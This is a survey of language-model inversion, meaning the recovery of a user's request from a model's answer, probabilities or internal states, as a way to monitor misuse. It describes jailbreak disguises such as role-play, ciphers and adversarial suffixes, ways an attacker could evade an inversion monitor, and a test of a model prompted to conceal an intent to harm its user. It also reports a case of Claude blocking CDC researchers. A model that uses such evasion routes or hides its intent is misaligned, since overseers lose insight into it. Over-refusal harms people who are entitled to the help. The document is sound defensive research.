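# Inferring the request behind an AI output to detect misuse

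## What it means to infer a request from an output

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The input text is the prompt, and the text the model produces is the output, or the answer when the prompt is a question or an instruction. An answer depends on its prompt and so carries information about it. For example, anyone who reads a model's recipe for lentil soup can guess roughly what the user typed, though not the exact words. *Inversion* means working out a model's input from its output, and the model or algorithm that does this is an *inverter*. A monitor can use inversion to check for misuse by guessing from the answer what the user asked for and then judging the guessed request. The *target model* is the language model whose use the monitor watches.

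On most commercial services, the prompt has two parts: a system prompt, which contains the application developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from users, and a user prompt, which the user types. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, treat the two as separate targets. An outsider can query an application repeatedly to collect many outputs from the same system prompt, but in their setting a user prompt produces only one output. A misuse monitor tries to infer the user prompt, so it often has only one output to work from.

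### Safety training and disguised prompts

Once a model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it further to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. This is called safety training. Many providers also run filters, which are separate classifiers that read the prompt before the model answers it. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Attackers commonly disguise the request by presenting it as part of a role-play, translating it into a language in which the model is worse at recognising harm, writing it in a cipher, or appending a string of characters that an automated search has found to work. The strength of safeguards varies a good deal between providers. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests systems with widely accessible jailbreaks in weapons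 development and offensive hacking, found that some resisted the attacks and others had numerous vulnerabilities.

The *plain request* is what the attacker wants, put in ordinary words. The *disguised prompt* is what the attacker sends. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, give the relation between them a compact form. Let S₀ be the plain request, M the target model and A the attack method, so that the disguised prompt is S = A(S₀, M) and the answer is M(S). A judge J, either a person or another language model, compares an answer with a request and returns 1 if the answer fulfils it. The attack has succeeded when

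J(S₀, M(S)) = 1.

The judge compares the answer with S₀, not with S. If an attacker asks for a heist story in the hope of getting a usable burglary plan, a harmless heist story fully satisfies the prompt but doesn't help the attacker.

A disguise must therefore hide the request from the filter and from the model's safety training, yet leave the model able to work out what the attacker wants, since otherwise the answer is useless. If it does both, the answer addresses the plain request, whatever the prompt looked like, so inversion can recover that request from the answer. Inversion can still fail if the attacker asks for the answer in a cipher and decodes it later, or splits a harmful task into innocuous-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, mentions the second tactic.

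For some time it was unclear how useful the answers to disguised prompts were. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, pointed out that a jailbreak can get past a refusal and still produce a poor answer, and that answers to harmful requests, such as bomb recipes, are hard to grade. They therefore made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and marked the results. They defined the jailbreak tax as the fraction of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys, so a model that gets 80% of the questions right without a jailbreak and 60% with one has a tax of 25%. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while others cut it by up to 92% in mathematics. The tax has shrunk with stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured an average loss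 of 33.1% for Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for its much larger Opus 4.6. Jailbroken answers from strong models can therefore be good enough to cause harm, but this also helps the inverter, which has a competent answer to read.

### Why a provider would look past the prompt

One objection to inferring the prompt is that the company running the model already has it. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) concede in *Language Model Inversion*, the paper that introduced the problem for language models, that the question is "pointless" in most contexts for this reason.

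An attacker chooses every word of a disguised prompt, often after many trials against the filter that will read it. The attacker controls the target model's answer only indirectly, through the prompt, and needs that answer to stay useful. Wang and colleagues built the backtranslation defence on this difference. An inverter infers a request from the answer, and the system refuses the user if the target model refuses the inferred request. They claim only that attackers find the answer "relatively harder" to manipulate, and an attacker can still tell the model how to phrase it.

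*SAID* (2025) looks for the plain request in the prompt rather than in the output. It has the target model read the user's input, ignore narrative wrapping, role-play and formatting tricks, and state the core goal in one sentence. When that works, it takes less compute than inferring the request from an output, because the model doesn't have to write an answer first. But the model reads the attacker's text directly, so any trick that misleads it about the request can also make it extract the wrong goal.

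The prompt alone also doesn't show how the target model will respond. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that a prompt in a training set has the same harm label for every model, although one model may refuse it, another may give a vague warning, and a third may comply in full. A classifier that sees only the prompt has to reject anything that could produce harm from any model. A monitor that sees the answer can let refusals and vague warnings through. But it can check the finished answer only after the model has done all the work, and if the service shows text to the user as the model writes it, some of the harmful text may already be on the screen.

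A provider can still use the prompt. An *exchange classifier* judges the prompt and answer together, and is the natural alternative to inversion for a provider. Inferring the request is therefore justified only if it adds something to such a classifier, and the asymmetry of control does not by itself show that it does.

Other monitors receive only the output. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a survey, lists places where people need to recognise machine-written text: social media, spam and phishing filters, review sites and scientific publishing. The operators of all these get the text without the prompt. Ye and colleagues add a case in which several computers share the work of running one model, and the last in the chain receives the output but not what the user typed. Investigators after an incident may have the prompts or only the output. According to ASIS International,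 a professional body for security managers, investigation logs into the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas showed that the perpetrator had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives. Inversion would have added nothing in that case, because the requests were already known. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) lists chat logs among the usual evidence, along with emails, file metadata and browsing histories. But if a suspect ran a downloadable model at home and deleted the session, a saved document could be all that remains.

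Even a monitor that sees only an AI's output can judge it without inferring the request. *ForeSight*, a 2026 paper on risk monitoring, includes a judge that gets an assistant's output without the user prompt and decides from that text alone whether it is harmful. The judge flags a borderline reply only if it would materially enable concrete harm, and the procedure doesn't include working out what the user wanted. Inferring the request adds a step, which is worthwhile only if the request is easier to judge than the answer. That should sometimes be the case, since judging three pages of chemistry may require an expert while judging the one-line request behind them may not.

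### From privacy attack to safety monitor

Researchers developed inversion to break confidentiality. Morris and colleagues trace the idea to work in the 2010s on simple statistical classifiers, and later on face recognition, where an attacker could use a model's outputs to reconstruct inputs that resembled its training data. They applied it to language models for a different purpose, to recover the hidden prompt that a company places before the user's text. Most of the field still treats inversion as an attack. Ye and colleagues describe it as a threat to user privacy and system security, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) concludes that the last-layer internal states of GPT-2, an early language model, are as sensitive as the input text. Much of the published evidence therefore measures how closely an attacker can reproduce a secret prompt, which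 is not what someone building a monitor needs to measure.

### The exact prompt, the plain request and the purpose

An inverter might try to recover the exact wording of the prompt, the plain request, or the user's purpose, meaning what the user intends to do with the answer. The literature on misuse tends to use "intent" for both the request and the purpose. For instance, the instructions to a safety classifier in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) separate the literal content of a prompt from any hidden harmful intent, and give an educational context as an example of a benign one. "Intent" there refers partly to what the user is asking for and partly to why.

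An example from Wang and colleagues shows how much the exact prompt can differ from the plain request. The plain request was for a plan to steal from a charity. The disguised prompt, written by an automated attack, cast the model as a criminal mastermind planning the heist of the century, with blanks for the victim and the sum. The target model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, complied. A perfect inverter, working from the answer, would have reproduced the disguised prompt word for word, but the provider already had that text and the target model had already failed to refuse it. The actual inverter produced "Steal from a high-value target." This is a poor reconstruction because it omits the charity and nearly all of the prompt's wording, but the target model refused it immediately.

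A monitor needs the plain request, which an inverter can recover well even if it is bad at copying the exact prompt. The exact prompt would still have some value to an outside investigator, since an elaborate role-play is a sign that the user was trying to get around a refusal. A provider already has the prompt and can see that sign without inversion.

The purpose behind a request may not appear in the output at all. A locksmith's apprentice and a burglar can type the same question and receive the same answer, and no inverter can tell from that answer which of them asked. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude typically cannot verify what people say about their intentions, and that a question about the tactics of people who prey on children could come from a predator or from a worried parent. Misjudging purpose can also harm people with benign aims. The Next Web reported in August 2026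 that Claude had blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, presumably because their questions looked much like those of someone planning harm.

Inferring the request from the answer can miss a purpose that the user stated. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife, which Claude should explain, and another who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill their sister, which Claude should not. If a model mistakenly answered the second user, its answer might be ordinary whittling instructions. An inverter would infer an ordinary question about whittling from those instructions, so the prompt is much better evidence of the user's purpose in this case.

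### Weighing the candidate requests

Many different requests can lead to the same answer, so inversion yields degrees of belief about what the user asked. Bayes' rule gives the form:

P(request | output) ∝ P(output | request) × P(request)

The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of a request given the output the monitor has seen. P(output | request) is the *likelihood*, the probability that the target model would have written this output if someone had made that request. P(request) is the *prior*, or how common the request is among the people who use the service. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every candidate request, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

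Take an invented case. A model has written instructions for picking a common type of door lock, and only two requests could have led to them. One is a hobbyist's question about how lock-picking works, and it makes up 98% of such requests. The other asks how to get into somebody else's house, and makes up the remaining 2%. Suppose the answer fits the burglary question slightly better, with a likelihood of 0.03 against 0.02. (For a real text of several hundred words both figures would be minute, but only their ratio affects the result.)

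| Candidate request | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby question | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 97% |
| Burglary question | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0006 | 3% |

The answer fits the burglary question better than the hobby question, but the burglary reading is still very probably wrong. The probability of burglary would rise much only if the answer contained something that hobbyists rarely get, such as advice on telling whether the occupants are away. If that made the answer thirty times as likely under the burglary question as under the hobby question, the posterior for burglary would be about 38%.

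Suppose the monitor instructs its inverter to name the most harmful request that could have produced the answer. Wang and colleagues do this by telling their inverter to give "the most harmful one" where several requests are possible. The inverter will report burglary without showing that its probability was 3%. The instruction is there because harmful requests are nearly always rare, so an inverter that always picked the most likely request would nearly always choose the innocent one. But the instruction in effect drops the prior from the formula. A monitor that blocked every such answer because of the report would turn away 97 hobbyists for every 3 burglars.

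The likelihood can be measured directly, and it is sometimes very informative. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a model one of two system prompts and collected its answers. He then used a base model, one without the later training that turns it into an assistant, to compute how probable each answer was given a description of each prompt. In one test, the first prompt gave the model a desire to harm the user and told it to conceal this, and the alternative was no special prompt. Amram filtered out any answer that looked suspicious. He scored the method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen set of answers from one source scores above a set from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the likelihoods summed over thirty answers, the AUC was 0.94. When asked directly which prompt had produced the answers,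 the model that wrote them scored 0.36 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.48.

This result is about hidden system prompts and only partly applies to user requests. Amram supplied the hypotheses in advance, while a monitor faces an open-ended range of possible requests. He also had equal numbers of answers from each source, so he could leave out the prior. A single item was also weak evidence. In a related test on number sequences from a model told to love either owls or trains, one sequence gave an AUC of 0.62 and thirty gave 0.96. Similarly, in the lock-picking case, one answer that favours burglary by 3 to 2 barely raises a prior of 2%. It would take ten such answers to one user, each providing independent evidence, to raise the probability of the burglary reading just above one half.

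The prior cannot be determined from the text of the answer alone. To think about it, Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the response that is best across all of them. The mix of users depends on context, so a question about dangerous doses means something different on a service whose system prompt describes a team of intensive-care doctors than on a general chatbot. The right response also depends on how much harm the answer could do, not only on the posterior. Anthropic holds that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others, and that others are fine even if most of the people asking mean ill, because they could do so little damage. A posterior of three per cent may therefore be far too high for a request about a pathogen but no cause for concern for one about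 a door lock.

### Measures of error

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer, and the *defence success rate* is one minus this. Both measure the whole system, so a monitor gets credit for refusals that the target model would have made without it. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo had a defence success rate of 94% with no defence added. Both rates also depend on what the judge counts as harmful. In most of their tests, a language model rated each answer for harm from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success for the attacker, which raises the defence success rate.

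Two further rates describe the monitor alone. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of harmful cases that it misses. The false positive rate differs from the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on the prior and can be very high where harmful requests are rare, even if the false positive rate is low. Both rates depend on whether the test set labels prompts or answers. If the target model refuses a harmful prompt and the monitor does not flag the refusal, that counts as a miss when the prompts are labelled but as a correct result when the answers are.

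The *exact recovery rate* is the share of prompts that an inverter reproduces word for word. It is the strictest measure in work on stolen prompts, but it is close to irrelevant for a misuse monitor. For example, the inverter that turned a heist fantasy into a five-word request to steal would have scored zero on it.

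## How accurately prompts can be recovered from text and token probabilities

Published inverters differ mainly in the information they use. Some receive only the text of an answer, others also receive the probabilities that the target model computed while writing it, and a few use the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Accuracy depends heavily on this information, and also on how researchers score a guess.

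### How researchers score a guess

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The usual scores compare the tokens of the guess with those of the true prompt. The exact recovery rate gives no credit for a near miss. *Token F1* gives partial credit and ignores word order. Precision is the share of the guess's tokens that occur in the prompt, recall is the share of the prompt's tokens that occur in the guess, and token F1 is their harmonic mean:

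F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*BLEU*, a score from machine translation, does take order into account. Researchers calculate the share of the guess's single tokens that also appear in the prompt, do the same for runs of two, three and four tokens, and take the geometric mean of the four shares. They lower the result if the guess is shorter than the prompt. Both scores are usually reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

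Suppose a user asked, "How can I get into my neighbour's house while they are away?" If whole words count as tokens, two possible guesses score as follows:

| Inferred request | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Burgling a house when the owners are out | 20 | 0 |
| How can I get into my house while they are away? | 96 | 74 |

The first guess conveys the harmful request, although it shares only the words "house" and "are" with the prompt. The second omits just one word, but the request now reads as if it came from someone locked out of their own home instead of a burglar. A monitor that judged the second guess would let the answer through.

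### Inversion from token probabilities

For each token it writes, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Llama 2, the Meta model used in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Morris and colleagues tested how much information these probabilities contain about earlier text. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, swapped one word in the first sentence for a synonym, and compared the model's probabilities with and without the swap. Far from the swapped word, the probabilities of likely tokens were almost the same in both versions, but those of unlikely tokens still differed. Most of the information about distant words is therefore in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which hardly affect which token the model picks.

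Morris and colleagues' inverter, which later papers call logit2text, uses only the probabilities for the first token after the prompt. It takes the logarithms of these 32,000 probabilities and splits them into 42 pieces. A small neural network converts each piece into the form a word takes inside T5, an older language model with 222 million parameters that turns one text into another. T5 then generates a guess at the prompt. They trained the system on Instructions-2M, a collection of 2.33 million prompts, each paired with the probabilities it produced. On held-out prompts to the seven-billion-parameter (7B) chat version of Llama 2, the system recovered 23% exactly, with a BLEU of 58 and a token F1 of 76.

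The guesses usually had the right topic and sentence structure but were less reliable on names. One guess turned a question about whether Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* into one about Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. Scores also dropped on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. On Anthropic HH, a set of human-written messages with a lot of toxic content, exact recovery fell to 6.6% and token F1 to 54.

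A single step leaves out whatever the target model reveals later in its answer. The obstacle to using more steps was size, since each one adds a list as long as the vocabulary. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, got round this with some linear algebra. At each step, the model's last layer produces a list of D numbers, h, and D is far smaller than the vocabulary. Every token i has its own fixed list of D weights, wᵢ, and the model computes the token's probability as

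pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h) / Z,

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and subtracting the value for some reference token r removes Z:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

The right-hand side is linear in h, so D different tokens give D linear equations in D unknowns. Unless some equations are redundant, the D differences contain all the information in h, and therefore all the information in the full list of probabilities. Nazir and colleagues use D + 100 randomly chosen tokens in case some equations are nearly redundant. They estimate that for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this cuts each step from 100,277 values to about 4,600. The inverter doesn't need the weights, because it learns to use the transformed h during training.

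The method, PILS, passes a sequence of these compressed lists to T5, one per step. On general instructions to Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51% of prompts exactly from 64 steps, compared with 23% for logit2text. On requests for computer code, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, which used only text. The extra steps help because a model tends to echo its prompt piece by piece as it writes. In one example, the inverter became confident that the prompt contained "afraid" when the answer reached "fear". An inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23% of the code prompts when given 16 steps and 57% when given 32.

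The code result is the best case. On Anthropic HH, PILS recovered 13% of prompts exactly, with a token F1 of 66. With the newer Llama 3 Instruct as the target and 32 steps, it exactly recovered 33% of prompts on general instructions and 5% on Anthropic HH. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 is harder to invert because it was trained more thoroughly in safety and instruction-following. If they are right, the method would do worse on current models than these scores suggest, because current models have had far more of this training than Llama 2.

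PILS also has to be trained for a specific target model. When Nazir and colleagues applied a PILS inverter trained on Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, a model from another company, its token F1 on general instructions was 38, while a text-based inverter transferred the same way scored 61. Logit2text's score fell from 76 to 44 when Morris and colleagues moved it from the 7B Llama 2 Chat to the 13B version. A provider that relied on probabilities would therefore probably have to retrain its inverter for each new model. Training PILS took about a week on four graphics processors, and the stored probabilities for two million 16-step answers filled more than 500 gigabytes.

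A provider running its own model can save the token probabilities, but outsiders may not have access to them all. Many services return only the text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. Morris and colleagues showed that an attacker can reconstruct the missing probabilities if the service lets users raise the odds of a chosen token. The attacker searches for the smallest boost that makes the model pick that token.

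### Searching for the exact input

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, do without a trained inverter. Their algorithm, SODA, searches for an input that makes the target model reproduce the observed probabilities. It needs the model's weights and the length of the input, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Fill every position of the input with an equal blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary.
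2. Run the model on the blend and measure how far its probabilities are from the observed ones.
3. Use the weights to calculate which tokens, at which positions, would narrow the gap, and shift the blend towards them. Then pull the blend part of the way back towards equality, so that it doesn't settle too early.
4. Replace the blend at each position with its strongest token and run the model on the resulting text. If the probabilities match, stop.
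5. Otherwise return to step 2. Clear the search's accumulated momentum at regular intervals, and less often start again from a random blend.

Skapars and colleagues tested it on strings of one to ten random tokens. With TinyStories, a model of only 33 million parameters, SODA recovered 79.5% exactly from the probabilities of one step, and the next-best published method recovered 19.7%. Ordinary language was easier than random tokens: the rate was 88% for Reddit comments and 96% for children's stories like those in the model's training data. But the rate collapsed as inputs grew longer, as these exact recovery rates for random strings show:

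| Target model | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 99.4% | 95.9% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 98.9% | 71.4% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 87.2% | 35.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 74.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-2 was easier to invert than a Qwen model a third of its size, apparently because Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large. With several restarts, SODA recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens. On realistic messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained personal data, it recovered none exactly and put 2.6% of the tokens in the right place. A role-play jailbreak can run to hundreds of tokens. (Recovery from a model's internal states is easier, as Skapars and colleagues point out, since those states exist for every position of the input and a search can settle one token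 at a time.)

Without probabilities, SODA mostly fails. It recovered 3.6% of the same random strings from 25 tokens of output text. But even one value per output token helps a lot. In a test on inputs of at most three tokens with 100 tokens of output, SODA recovered 17% of inputs exactly from the text alone and 69% when it also had the value for the most likely token at each step. A provider that might want to invert an answer later could store these values in little space.

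Skapars and colleagues present SODA as a forensic tool for finding the input behind an output after an incident and for detecting fake reports. If someone publishes an offensive text and attributes it to a company's model, the company can use SODA to search for an input that would have produced it. In the experiments that used token probabilities, SODA never returned a false match, even when given the wrong input length, so a match would be strong evidence that the model wrote the text in response to that input.

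A failed search is harder to interpret. Skapars and colleagues found that a 1,000-step search finds 90% of random four-token inputs, so it has a 10% chance of missing such an input when one exists. The chance that an input exists after a failed search also depends on how believable the accusation was beforehand, just as the posterior for a request depends on its prior. They leave this out when they reason that, after a failed search, the company can conclude with 90% confidence that no four-token input produced the text.

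In practice, an accuser will normally have only a screenshot or copied text, without token probabilities, and SODA rarely recovers the prompt from text alone. If the company had saved the probabilities, it would probably have saved the prompt as well. For now, forensic use is limited to very short prompts that were lost while their output probabilities were kept.

### Inversion from text alone

Morris and colleagues also trained T5 to guess prompts from the text of Llama 2's answers alone. It recovered none exactly but got many of the words right. Its token F1 was 65, not far below the 76 that logit2text reached using probabilities.

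*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced output2prompt, which uses more text in place of token probabilities. It works from the answers to ordinary questions and needs no jailbreak. According to Nazir and colleagues, it recovers a system prompt by sending the application four requests, each for 16 short outputs: sentences describing itself, questions a user could ask it, situations in which it would be useful, and comparisons with ChatGPT. A T5 model encodes each of the 64 outputs separately, then writes one prompt from all of them together. Encoding them separately keeps the computation proportional to the number of outputs, whereas encoding them jointly would make it grow with the square. In tests by Nazir and colleagues, output2prompt recovered 21% of general instructions to Llama 2 Chat exactly and 17% of code prompts, but only 1.2%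 of the prompts in Anthropic HH.

*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) puts training at 1.92 million queries, 64 for each of 30,000 prompts. The paper's own method needs no training, only five answers to the same prompt. It asks GPT-3.5 for five candidate prompts that could have led to the answers, runs each candidate through the model, and counts the words that the new answer shares with the original five. GPT-3.5 then describes how the new answer differs from the originals and revises the candidate accordingly. The method keeps the best candidates for the next round and returns the best one after five rounds. Recovering one prompt takes 230 queries, which is far too many for a monitor that has to check every answer.

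Li and Klabjan started with a simpler version of the inverter that guessed the prompt from one answer. For a hidden prompt asking for start-up ideas, its guess included customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, which were details from that particular answer and were not in the prompt. With five answers, the inverter could compare them and leave out the details that changed. This matters for monitoring because an inverter with a single answer cannot make that comparison, so it may attribute to the user details that the model added.

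Li and Klabjan report only cosine similarity, which makes it hard to judge how good their guesses are. A separate model converts the guess and the real prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the score depends on the angle between the two lists. The same guesses scored 90 with one OpenAI embedding model and 71 with another. Poor guesses can also score well. In tests by Morris and colleagues, GPT-3.5's guesses had a BLEU score of 4 but a cosine similarity of 78. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out because nearly everything scores high on it.

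Ye and colleagues' method, Inv²A, tries to recover a user's prompt from one answer by having the target model itself write the guess. They reason that a model that has learned how prompts lead to answers has implicitly learned something about the reverse. Feeding the answer back in directly doesn't work (with GPT-2, the BLEU score was 4.75), so they train an encoder to translate the answer into a list of vectors that the target model can take as input, and leave the target model unchanged. In the first stage of training, the encoder learns to give similar vectors to different answers to the same prompt, which makes it less sensitive to differences in wording. In the second, it learns to produce vectors from which the target model writes the correct prompt. The method requires the model's weights, which a provider has. One inversion took 0.8 seconds on a single high-end processor.

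Ye and colleagues tested their method on nine datasets, eight of user prompts and one of system prompts, with Llama 2 Chat 7B as the target model. It recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 42 and a token F1 of 66. Output2prompt, limited to one answer, recovered 4.0%. Before testing, they fine-tuned the target model on each dataset so that its answers would follow the prompts closely, which probably made the answers easier to invert.

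They also used a measure closer to what a monitor needs, asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the true prompt and the guess were "likely to produce similar outputs" and counting how often it said yes. Inv²A scored 74%. GPT-4o itself, given four examples and asked to guess the prompt, scored 65%. That was higher than the trained output2prompt's 59%, although GPT-4o's BLEU was lower (27 against 35). GPT-4o was judging its own guesses here, which may have helped it. But it also did well on Anthropic HH. With the 13B Llama 2 as the target, its token F1 was 57, compared with 58 for Inv²A, which was trained on the smaller model. Someone building a monitor may not need a specially trained inverter, particularly as general-purpose models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o.

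The newest of these methods, from *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. Starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the target model's vocabulary, the researchers let the target model continue for up to 256 tokens. They reverse the token order of each resulting text, train a new model on the reversed texts, and then fine-tune it on 400 real prompts with the target model's answers. To recover the prompt behind an answer, they give the new model the reversed answer, let it continue past the answer's beginning, and reverse what it writes. The method needs only one answer and doesn't use the target model's weights or probabilities. Generating the synthetic text for one pass through the vocabulary takes about an hour on one processor. Other researchers have used reverse-trained models as monitors.

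Suhail and colleagues tested PTP on 100 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the target. PTP's BLEU was 63, against 41 for the best version of output2prompt. Output2prompt scored slightly higher on cosine similarity, 89 to 86, so PTP's advantage may lie in matching the wording more than the meaning. PTP's results split into two groups, with many nearly perfect guesses and a tail of poor ones. It did worse on unfamiliar material. Its BLEU was 17 when the answers came from Llama 2, and 26 when the real prompts used for fine-tuning came from Instructions-2M instead of ShareGPT.

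### The scores side by side

The table gives each method's main result for user prompts or short inputs. It omits Reverse Prompt Engineering, for which Li and Klabjan report no exact recovery rate, BLEU or token F1.

| Method | What the inverter uses | Target model and test prompts | Exact recovery | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit2text | Probabilities, 1 step | Llama 2 7B Chat, general instructions | 23% | 58 | 76 |
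| PILS | Probabilities, 64 steps | Llama 2 7B Chat, general instructions | 51% | 79 | 89 |
| SODA | Weights; probabilities, 1 step | TinyStories, 1–10 random tokens | 80% | – | – |
| SODA | Weights; 25 tokens of text | TinyStories, 1–10 random tokens | 4% | – | – |
| output2prompt | One answer | Llama 2 7B Chat, eight instruction datasets | 4% | 35 | 60 |
| Inv²A | Weights; one answer | Llama 2 7B Chat, eight instruction datasets | 10% | 42 | 66 |
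| PTP | One answer | Qwen3 0.6B, ShareGPT | unclear | 63 | unclear |

Only rows with the same target model and test prompts allow a fair comparison. SODA's 80% was measured on a tiny model with inputs of at most ten tokens, so it does not show that SODA is better than PILS. PTP and Inv²A were tested on different target models and prompts, and PTP's fine-tuning prompts came from the same collection as its test prompts, so PTP's BLEU of 63 does not show that it beats Inv²A.

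PTP's exact match and token F1 scores are missing because they contradict each other. Suhail and colleagues report 64.8 for exact match and 63.6 for token F1. A prompt recovered word for word has a token F1 of 100, so the average token F1 cannot be lower than the exact match rate. At least one must measure something other than its name suggests, so neither should be ranked with the other scores.

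Access to token probabilities helps recover a prompt word for word. SODA gives the cleanest evidence, because the algorithm and inputs are the same in both rows. Access helps much less with recovering the gist, as the text-only baseline of Morris and colleagues suggested.

### One answer or many

System prompts are hard to recover word for word, even from several outputs. Inv²A recovered only 0.4% of them exactly from eight outputs per prompt, compared with 10.4% of user prompts from one output each. System prompts are longer and often specify a role, a tone and an area of knowledge all at once. Nazir and colleagues add that chat models learn in training not to reveal them. PILS had a token F1 of only 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts, but in those tests it was given the answer to just one question, "Who are you?"

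The order reverses under the GPT-4o measure, with 94% for system prompts and 74% for user prompts. Some of this may be due to the dataset. GPT-3.5 wrote the dataset's system prompts from descriptions of real applications, and the published examples open with a similar formula and name the application's job in the first sentence. A guess that identifies the job correctly will often be judged likely to produce similar outputs, even if it invents most of the detail.

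A provider that monitors user prompts has the disguised prompt, so it could run it four more times without showing the user the results, then give all five answers to the inverter. That should help separate what the user asked for from what one answer happened to include, as it did for Li and Klabjan. Generating five answers to every prompt would cost too much, but a provider could do it for the few cases that a cheaper check had already flagged.

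### What the scores mean for a monitor

A monitor can tolerate a lot of rewording in the recovered prompt. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the prompt "How can nations resolve disputes through diplomacy?" was recovered as "Describe the diplomatic process for resolving disputes between nations." That guess has a token F1 of 25 when counted in whole words, but any judge would treat the two requests alike.

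Average scores hide the errors that matter, which are those that change what the user is asking for. Inverters tend to keep the topic and form of a question but lose names and qualifications. This is often harmless, but it matters if the lost detail is whose house the user wants to enter, or which of two similar chemicals they want to make. In an example from Suhail and colleagues, the original prompt was about whether it is appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors, which can be illegal price-fixing. PTP's guess was about reducing "the difficulty level in the market" for a product that was "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". They regard the guess as a success because it led the target model to a similar answer, but a monitor relying on it would have missed the possible price-fixing.

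When an answer is short or in a restricted format, it may not contain enough information for any inverter to identify the prompt, so a monitor would have to guess. Ye and colleagues note that "3-1" and "1+1" both produce "2". Li and Klabjan had trouble recovering a system prompt that told the model to reply only in pictures made of keyboard characters.

The test prompts also differ from the ones a monitor must handle. They are mainly ordinary instructions, coding requests, mathematics problems and chat messages, and none of the named test sets consists of disguised prompts. Nazir and colleagues mention detecting malicious prompts as a possible use for inversion, but they do not test it. Wang and colleagues tested their backtranslation defence on disguised prompts, but its success rate as a defence doesn't directly measure how accurately it guessed the prompts.

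Anthropic HH comes closest to misuse because it includes openly harmful requests. Every method that researchers tested on both Anthropic HH and general instructions to Llama 2 Chat scored lower on Anthropic HH. But openly harmful requests often lead to refusals. When Nazir and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat about the best way to kill someone, it declined, so the inverter had only the refusal to work from. A successful jailbreak produces a full answer, which contains much more detail about the request. However, that detail may be embedded in a story or script, and an inverter might well output a request for a story.

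An inverter trained on ordinary prompts could have an advantage here, because it has learned to write plain instructions and has seen few elaborately disguised ones. To test this, researchers would have to collect successful jailbreaks whose plain request is known, infer a request from each answer, and have a judge decide whether the two requests ask for the same harmful thing. They would also have to run the inverter on harmless answers about similar topics to see how often it invents a harmful request.

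## Recovering the request from a model's internal states

A provider that runs the target model can read its *activations*, also known as hidden states, as well as its answers and token probabilities. Activations are the lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token in a text. In most chat models, the activations at one position depend only on that token and the ones before it. An inverter given these activations can reconstruct short prompts perfectly. Turning activations into a plain statement of the request is a different problem, and there is much less evidence on it.

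### Different prompts produce different states

Some parts of a language model discard information. One common step rescales each list of numbers to a standard size, for example, so two lists that differ only in size come out the same. Many researchers therefore assumed that different prompts could end in the same state, which would make exact recovery impossible. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Write r(s; θ) for the final activations at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. With probability one,

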